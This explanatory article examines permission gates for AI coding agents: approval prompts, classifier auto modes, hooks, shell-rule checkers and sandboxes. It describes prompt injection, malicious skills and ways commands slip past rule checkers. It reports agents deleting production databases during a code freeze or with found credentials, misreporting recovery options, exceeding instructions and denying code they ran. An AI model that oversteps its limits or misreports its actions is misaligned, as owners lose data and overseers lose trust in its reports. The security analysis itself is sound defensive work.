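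An experiment in the August article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, which uses a second model in place of the person, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

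| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Using these testers as a second check on everything would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

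The study probably underestimates careful developers. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, so a developer guarding a production database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The commands looked dangerous as written, which suits a model that judges text. The experiment doesn't measure how well developers or the model would catch a harmless-looking command that runs a harmful script.

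Independent research has found a similar decline with other security warnings. In a three-week field experiment that Vance and colleagues published in 2018, people heeded phone permission warnings less often as the warnings were repeated, though the decline was slower when the warnings changed their appearance. But Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, compared with 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A warning that appears rarely and is usually right may therefore still work, which is a reason to save prompts for decisions that need a person.

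Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with `python`. These rules remove the prompt even when an agent runs a script that nobody has read.

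### A second model

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In the design Anthropic described in March, the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each one.

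The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't bias it toward approval. It doesn't receive tool output either, because an attacker's instructions usually enter there. A separate check scans tool output for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

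| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in staff sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

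False alarms are less disruptive here than at a permission prompt. The agent receives the reason for the block and can try something safer, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry instead of taking up a person's time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system involves the person again.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on much harder requests. They wrote 128 that left the target or scope unclear, such as a request to cancel stale jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%). The classifier never received 51 of the unsafe actions, because the agent made them as file edits inside the project. It allowed 64 of the 91 it received (70%). It also blocked 22 of 69 safe actions (32%).

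The 81% probably overstates the problem for most users. The test simulated cloud storage and job queues with files in the project folder, so an agent could "delete" stored data by editing a text file. Deleting from real cloud storage usually takes a command or a web request, which the classifier does check. The 70% is harder to dismiss, although the requests were deliberately ambiguous and a model labelled the actions; a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. In a test with attacks from Apollo Research, a safety organisation, changes to auto mode cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

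OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, acts at a different point. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, for example to use the network or write elsewhere. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the proposed action and relevant tool outputs. The tool outputs give it more context than Anthropic's classifier has, but they may contain text written by an attacker. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

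Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of those involving the main kinds of prompt injection. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, though they consider many of the additional missed actions too minor to block. On real requests from OpenAI staff, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false alarm rate only if the users were right to approve those actions, and the experiment with paid testers gives a reason to doubt that they were.

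The only direct comparison of the two products, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, used 72 prompt injection scenarios with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without auto mode, so its classifier had almost nothing to stop. The comparison is better evidence about Auto-review, which reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

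### Judging a script by its name

These reviewers mostly check whether the user authorised an action. They are much less suited to finding out what an unfamiliar script does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic's classifier receives the contents, because they were part of an earlier tool call. If the script was already in the workspace, the classifier receives the command but not the file, even if the agent has just read it. The default rules treat running code from an outside repository as a reason to block, except when the agent is installing packages that the project already lists.

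*Shall We Approve?* measured what this missing information costs. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin, with the same request, command and files except that the tool's code does nothing wrong. The researchers' gate, Caper, is the snapshot-and-restore design mentioned in the first section. It runs each command in a container with no network and reports what happened to an approving model. They gave the same model different kinds of evidence:

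| Evidence given to the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted from the command and the files it refers to | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same conversation and command, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Reading the files helped the model stop harm but didn't help it clear harmless tools. Compiled tools can't explain most of that failure, because they appeared in only about a quarter of the tasks. The model seems to have kept treating code as risky when it had only predicted the code's behaviour. If a gate blocked three in five harmless tools, users would soon look for ways around it.

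The observed effects accounted for the difference between 61.8% and 1.0%. In one task, a compiled deployment tool also replaced a source file's contents with a comment. The report listed the change, and the approving model blocked the command without anyone having to decompile the tool. On SABER, the median wait for approval was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

Caper's results depend on harm showing up during a trial run. In this benchmark, the harm was always a deleted or overwritten file, which is easy to notice by comparing the workspace before and after the run. A harmful program could escape notice by detecting the container and behaving well, or by waiting a week to act. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about Caper.

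When auto mode ran on these tasks, 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. When Caper replaced its classifier in the same harness, the figure fell to 6.9%. The test used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier instead of an Anthropic model, so 62.7% isn't the rate for the product as sold. But a different model still wouldn't have seen the contents of a file that the classifier never received.

### Fixed rules and hooks

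A hook can enforce a rule without relying on a model's judgement. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes how this works in Claude Code. Before a tool call, the harness runs the hook, which is a program supplied by the user, and passes it the proposed call. If the hook exits with status code 2, the harness blocks the call and gives the model the hook's message instead of a result. The agent can then correct the call and try again, and the hook checks the new version too.

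YUL uses this mechanism to check dependencies. When an agent is about to write a project's dependency list or run an install command that names a version, YUL looks up each package in its public registry. It blocks the call if the package doesn't exist or if the requested version excludes the latest release. Nonexistent packages are a security risk because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it.

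Sharma and colleagues gave two agents 60 tasks, three times each, with and without YUL. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 requested an outdated version in 29% of the runs where it declared the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With YUL, Opus moved to the latest release in 39 of 42 outdated runs, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. More than half of these outdated runs involved GitHub Actions, a service for automating project tasks, where both agents nearly always recalled an old version from memory. Among the other outdated runs, YUL corrected 10 of 13 for Opus and all 25 for DeepSeek.

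The rule works well for what it checks, but the latest version isn't always the safest. If an attacker takes over a popular package and publishes a malicious release, YUL would reject the older, clean version and direct the agent to the malicious one. The rule also conflicts with pinning a reviewed version, since the pin counts as outdated as soon as a new release appears. A hook could use the same mechanism to require a version that somebody has already inspected, which would fit better with inspection before execution.

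Rules about shell commands are harder to get right. The checker reads the command's text to determine whether it matches a rule. If it does, the agent passes the original text to the shell, which interprets it again. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the checkers of eight coding agents with what happened when a standard shell ran the same commands. Sometimes the checker and the shell split the text into commands differently, so the shell ran a command that the checker had never examined.

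More often, they agreed on the command, but the rule's author hadn't accounted for everything the program could do. For example, `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from a file, looks safe under a read-only policy, but it writes its result to a second file if the command names one. Six of the eight checkers allowed a command that used this to write outside the workspace. Of 55 cases of this general kind, every checker allowed at least 9, and the most permissive allowed 47.

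Li then had two models run such commands through the real products. The forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 attempts against configured restrictions. The models had direct instructions to run the commands, so this measures how well the gates held, not how often an attacker would succeed. Li reported the newly found defects to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and did not publish the details needed to exploit those without a fix.

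A stricter design can close much of this gap. Li's ShellPlan interprets a command once, checks the result and runs exactly that, so the shell doesn't interpret it again. In a test with ten models, none of the 90 attacks succeeded against ShellPlan, compared with 62 with no gate and 6 with a language model as the gate. ShellPlan took about a millisecond per task, while the language model took six seconds. But agents using ShellPlan completed only 74 of 100 harmless tasks instead of 93, and smaller models accounted for most of the drop. ShellPlan also refuses ordinary commands it can't yet handle, including `cd`, which changes the current folder.

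ShellPlan's guarantees don't cover test runners and similar programs that run project code, because you can't tell from the command what that code does. Fixed rules are therefore best for questions with an exact answer, such as whether a file's hash matches the inspected one.

### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate also fails if an action bypasses it. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 104 ways for a malicious skill to cause harm across 11 open-source agents. Eight of the agents had configurable approval settings, which covered 89 of the attacks. With the strictest usable settings, 31 of the 89 still worked.

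In nine of those cases, the agent had a rule for the action but never consulted it. Kimi Code CLI, for instance, accepted the user's list of forbidden actions but didn't load it at startup. In the other 22, the rule did not cover the action, often because it governed shell commands but not tools that read files. The problem was very uneven. OpenClaw accounted for 22 of the 31 surviving attacks, while none survived in OpenCode, Cline or Mistral Vibe. (In 18 of the 58 cases that didn't survive, the attack simply failed to recur, with no evidence that the gate had stopped it.)

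A user can find this kind of fault by testing the gate with a harmless action that it should block, and repeating the test after each update. Reading the settings won't reveal the fault, because they look correct.

### What a sandbox stops when every check fails

A sandbox doesn't have to recognise a harmful command to stop it from changing files. Li ran the same 55 misleading commands inside Codex's read-only sandbox, and none of them changed a file. But when the user had also written rules allowing common inspection programs, the tested version of Codex ran matching commands outside the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 got through. A user who adds such a rule to see fewer prompts can unknowingly remove the stronger protection. Approving a command should never loosen the sandbox unless the user has asked for that separately.

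Agents need to write files to be useful, so most real work happens in a less restrictive sandbox. In Li's tests, Codex's workspace setting blocked every attempted write outside the project and protected Git's own files. It allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as OpenAI intended, but these included deleting source code. This kind of sandbox therefore confines any damage to the project, but the project may be what the user cares about most.

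Secrets are a similar problem, because a script can read any password or key the sandbox makes available. With the network off, the script can't send a secret out directly, but it can print it or write it to a file that somebody later publishes. Caper tries to catch this by reporting when a command reads a protected file.

The sandbox's output can also do harm later. A program with no network access can add a malicious line to the project's source code, and that line may run with full permissions on a colleague's laptop or a company server. Somebody still has to review the changes before they leave the sandbox, with the usual difficulties of code review.

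Many agents don't provide even this much protection by default. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 11 agents they studied switched on a sandbox by default, though one, DB-GPT, isolated the code it executed in another way. The 11 did not include Codex or Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs in a sandbox on the user's machine by default, with the network off and writing usually limited to the workspace. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as an option for users who want fewer prompts, and calls it safe but laborious to configure. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's introduction to that feature, still recommended using it in an isolated environment.

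### Dividing the work

These gates are more useful together than as alternatives, and their order matters. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review considered the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask a person about only 3. The sandbox prevented most of the interruptions, but without the reviewer a person would still have faced 720 prompts.

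For a script that nobody has read, a sensible arrangement starts with a sandbox that has no network access and no valuable credentials. A fixed rule can then check whether the script's hash matches that of a version somebody has inspected. If it doesn't, a second model should receive the script's contents and, where a trial run is safe, a report of its effects. The agent can gather this evidence, but it shouldn't be able to approve its own command. If the check fails or is inconclusive, the command should stay blocked.

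People are better at deciding what they want than at spotting one bad command among hundreds, so approval prompts should be rare and should state the consequence, such as "this will delete the production database and its backups", instead of only showing the command. This matters most for actions on remote systems, where a local sandbox can't undo the result. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In a case like PocketOS, giving the agent credentials that could not delete the production database would have been even safer.

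## Should agents be required to inspect before they execute?

Someone has to choose the rule that a gate enforces. The simplest rule would require the agent to read every unfamiliar program before running it, which is reasonable for a short script but much less so for every package in a large project. A better rule would let the agent either read the code or run it where it can do no lasting harm.

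### The case for a requirement, and the case against

Reading a 300-line script costs about a cent and takes seconds, while running it unread could delete a database or leak a password, and the damage may be permanent. Users often haven't read the scripts they ask agents to run, so nobody will have read them unless the agent does. Agents don't reliably read scripts unless told to, so a requirement would make them do it more consistently.

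*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a safety prompt that similarly weighs the short delay of pausing to confirm against the serious harm an unwanted action can do. Sixty pauses in one session add up to a long delay, so the prompt lets the agent take local, reversible actions, such as running tests, without confirming. But running tests executes the project's code, and agents have leaked planted secrets this way.

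One objection to requiring inspection is that it creates false assurance. In most trials of the module shadowing study, the agent read the planted file first and the payload still ran. All of those trials would comply with a rule that only required reading, and a user who hears that the agent "inspected" a script may give the agent more access. Supporters can reply that every check is imperfect, and that the agent should state what its check covered. That helps, but if opening a file is enough to satisfy the rule, agents will mostly do only that. The rule should instead require the agent to work out what the program does, and not to run the command if it can't.

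Delay is a weaker objection to inspection for short scripts, and reusing stored results reduces the delay for code that somebody has already checked. Delay remains a serious objection for large dependency trees, where clearing false alarms can take longer than reading the code.

The objection about refusals is harder to answer. The test of a preloaded defensive skill showed that a safeguard can make agents overreact to harmless skills, and many users would switch off such a safeguard. But requiring agents to inspect doesn't require them to refuse. An agent that distrusts a script can sometimes do the work another way, as Sonnet 5 did when it rejected a planted calculator and used the spreadsheet instead. This doesn't help when the script is the only practical way to do the job.

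Containment challenges the need for inspection more directly, because a script that can't reach anything valuable can do little harm even if nobody understands it. A sandbox won't prevent a helper from calculating the wrong figure, but comparing the result with a known case may find that error more reliably than reading the code. The stronger argument for inspection is that some work needs access to valuable things. A deployment script has to reach the production system, so a sandbox that blocks this access also blocks the task. Inspection is most useful for this kind of code, which has to run with the ability to cause lasting damage.

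### Does the user's order settle the matter?

Users can take risks with their own machines, and an agent that questions every order is a poor assistant. But someone who asks an agent to run `value_company.py` normally wants a valuation, and naming the file doesn't mean they agree to let the script email a password to a stranger. The order gives the agent good reason to pursue the valuation, but it is weak evidence about what the script contains. The evidence is stronger if the user says they wrote the script.

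If the user repeats the order after the agent has explained what it found, they are accepting a known risk, and the agent should usually go ahead. Two important exceptions are when the harm could fall on other people, such as clients whose data the script would expose, and when somebody else sets the rules for the machine.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) examine the second exception. They work at Pheo, which makes the gate they tested. Their main example is a skill from the company oomol that tells the agent to download and immediately run oomol's installer. The registry's scanners rated the skill clean, and Taneja and Weber agree that it is an ordinary installer. A two-person startup might let an agent run it unattended.

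A bank might not accept an agent that runs scripts without inspecting them. CIS Control 2.7, part of a widely used set of security controls, calls for technical measures that allow only authorised scripts to run. The US government's NIST SP 800-53 has a similar control for software that users install, and its prohibited installations include software with "unknown or suspect pedigrees". Taneja and Weber did not survey organisations, and they acknowledge that assessors have no settled way of applying these controls to agents.

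The bank's objection doesn't depend on what the installer contains, so the agent can't answer it by reading more carefully. Control 2.7 requires authorisation, which an agent can't grant itself. The bank could authorise particular scripts in advance by approving their hashes, and the agent might then not need to read them. An inspection rule therefore can't replace an organisation's policy on what may run.

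These cases are fairly common. Taneja and Weber's tool checked 29,257 skills that every scanner and the registry's reviewing model had rated clean. It flagged 705 as containing instructions to do something many organisations forbid, usually to download and run remote code. The flagged skills came from 135 publishers, but 506 came from one, oomol. In a hand check of 100 flagged skills, the tool was right about 92, and none of those 92 showed signs of malicious intent.

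### When the agent writes the command itself

An agent often composes its own commands, even when following somebody's instructions. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that Claude Sonnet 5 ran while following the documentation of 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation, and about a third were of a type missing from its code examples. All of these were ordinary shell commands and not a more dangerous type, so the result isn't alarming, but a reviewer can't learn exactly what will run by reading the documentation.

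An agent knows the text of a command it has just written, but it may not know the state of the system the command will act on. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and then rebuilds the program. In one workspace, the clean-up step deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's Git history. Because the command is the same in both, the agent has to read the file that defines the clean-up step, or try the command on a disposable copy, to find out what it will delete.

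The user's wording can also leave the target unclear. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji kept each task's environment and correct action the same but varied how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one" when several things were old, were the main reason agents acted on the wrong object. If more than one object fits the description, inspecting the system further may not reveal which one the user meant, and the agent needs to ask.

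Agents exceed their instructions more often than they make operating errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines episodes in real sessions where an agent's work went against what the developer wanted. It classes 10.2% of them as overreach, such as changing code when the developer had only asked a question. Another 2.9% involved operating errors, including wrong paths and tests run against the wrong target. Agents corrected about a fifth of these operating errors themselves, often because the tool's output exposed the mistake immediately, but the output comes too late if the command has permanently deleted something.

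### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a service for building and running software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the production system. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

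When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked after some queries returned no data. It also told him that rolling back to an earlier state would not work. He recovered the data anyway. According to The Stack, Replit had documented that rollbacks included database changes.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company, Railway, published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent ran into a credential problem in the staging environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data.

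Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but the agent had used the programming interface, which deleted them immediately. The documentation already warned that the interface did this. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the warning in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*.

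The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that they had disappeared with the volume, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but that Railway also kept separate disaster backups and later recovered all the data. Crane wrote while the recovery was still uncertain, so both accounts may have been accurate when written.

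Different checks could have helped at different points:

| Check | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run (showing what a command would do without doing it) | A list of proposed changes would have given Lemkin a chance to object | A written plan would have revealed the deletion, though the interface itself asked for no confirmation |
| Confirming the target | Checking the database connection should have shown that it led to production | Looking up the volume's ID should have shown that production used it |
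| Reading back a result | The empty queries were a reason to stop and find out why | After the deletion, this could only have confirmed the loss |
| Testing a backup | A trial rollback would have shown that recovery was possible | A trial restore to another location would have shown which copies PocketOS could recover without the volume |

Confirming the target is the most useful check in both cases because it is quick and comes before the damage. It might not have been enough in the Replit case, where the agent ignored a freeze that already prohibited the change and might also have ignored the result of the check. A backup test wouldn't have prevented either deletion, but the owner would have known beforehand how much they could lose.

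A dry run in a disposable container would not have shown which data Railway would delete at PocketOS. Caper, the trial-run gate from *Shall We Approve?*, blocks network access because it can't reverse effects outside the container, so it would have reported the attempt to contact Railway but not the deletion. For a remote system, the agent needs a read-only query or a preview from the service itself.

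In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones and improved its rollbacks. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. These changes help even when an agent skips every check.

Similar reports have continued. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Such reports don't show how often agents cause this kind of damage. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), which studies failures reported on GitHub, notes that a failure rate can't be calculated from a collection of failures, because it leaves out the tasks that went well.

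### Is a line in the instruction file enough?

Developers can easily add an instruction like "inspect every script before running it" to a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of a session. But the Replit and PocketOS agents had written instructions too. Crane says the coding tool's prompt and the project's rules were both meant to prevent destructive actions at PocketOS. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive Git commands, so read very literally, it would not have covered a storage volume.

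Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents follow such files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared real instruction files with the changes agents later made in the same projects. For each instruction, a language model wrote a small program to check whether a change complied. Of the 2,053 instructions that applied to at least one change, agents followed 54.4% every time, 37.3% never, and the remaining 8.3% some of the time. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

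These figures are rough. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and about a quarter applied to only one, which makes it more likely that an instruction will appear to be always or never followed. Even when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions with at least five relevant changes, most still fell at one extreme. They also checked a sample of the programs used to measure compliance by hand, and only 71% correctly tested what the instruction asked for. Some of these errors would understate compliance, while other features of the method would overstate it.

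Voria and colleagues could only study instructions that leave evidence in the finished files, so these results would not cover an inspection rule. They give "run the linter" as an example of an instruction that leaves no such evidence (a linter is a program that checks code for common mistakes), and reading a script before running it leaves none either. An organisation that relies on an inspection rule needs a log of what the agent opened and ran, and in what order.

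Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared an instruction file with a gate, a fixed filter that could block forbidden requests before they reached a simulated service. He gave coding agents small projects with no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of similar length. Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send out a token, and a recommendation to install a made-up package. The gate was available for the first three temptations.

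With the filter on, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without a file and 2 of 45 with the rules file, and the filter blocked every attempt. All five runs came from one agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. With the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in three of those.

The study can't show whether the rules file prevented anything. A mistake in Dhuri's script left the filter on for these three temptations, both in the runs with no file and in those with the rules file, so he never saw what would have happened without the filter. One small result from the destructive tests favours the file. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without a file. In five runs with a rule against using such credentials, no found token reached the service, although the filter had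 to block one attempt. PocketOS's agent also used a token it had found, so a rule of this kind is worth having.

The file also unexpectedly lowered one agent's score. It included an instruction to require a unique key with certain requests, so that repeating a request would have no further effect, and another to implement exactly what the task specified. Codex applied the first instruction to parts of the program where the task hadn't specified a key, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. An instruction to "inspect everything" could conflict in the same way with an instruction to finish without interruptions, and different agents could resolve the conflict differently.

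An instruction file is a good place to explain what to check and why, but it shouldn't be the only thing protecting a production database from an agent. Dhuri's filter worked because he could list the forbidden requests in advance. A gate can likewise enforce a simple rule, such as blocking any file whose hash has no stored result, even though it can't verify that the agent understood what it read.

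### What a sound rule would say

Under one workable rule, an agent could run code that no trusted person or tool has checked only if it first read enough to know what the code will do, or if it ran the code where it can't cause lasting harm. Before making a change it can't undo, the agent would have to look up exactly what the change will affect and make sure the user wants it.

Five more specific requirements would make this harder to satisfy in name only:

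1. Finish the check before starting the run. Agents have sent both commands at once and recognised the attack after it had succeeded. A harness can prevent this by holding the run until the result of the check has come back and the agent has had a turn to respond to it.

2. Treat a failed read as a reason to stop. An error message, or the first 80 lines of a longer file, tells the agent very little about the rest. Stopping needn't end the task, because the agent can use another tool to read the file, write its own version, or ask the user.

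3. Scale the depth of inspection to the possible loss. A table-formatting script in an empty container may need only a quick look. A script that holds production credentials calls for reading its local imports, confirming the target and having a tested backup. This follows from the break-even rule, since a larger possible loss justifies a more expensive check.

4. Isolate what the agent can't read. This covers compiled files and code that a script downloads as it runs. The isolated program should have no valuable credentials and no unnecessary network access, and somebody should check its output before using it elsewhere.

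5. Report what ran. The report should say which unfamiliar programs the agent ran, which parts it had read, and what it couldn't check, so that the user can still limit any damage. The list of programs should come from the harness's log, because agents have denied running code that a monitor recorded.

A good track record is a weak reason to relax the third requirement when the possible loss is permanent. If an action goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$ each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of $N$ successes in a row is

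$$(1 - \epsilon)^N$$

Taneja and Weber criticise trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Even an action that goes wrong 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row. The clean record may also depend heavily on the person reviewing each action, who will no longer be there once the agent works alone. Their policy therefore never lets an agent take certain actions unattended, including destructive commands and running remote code, however clean its record.
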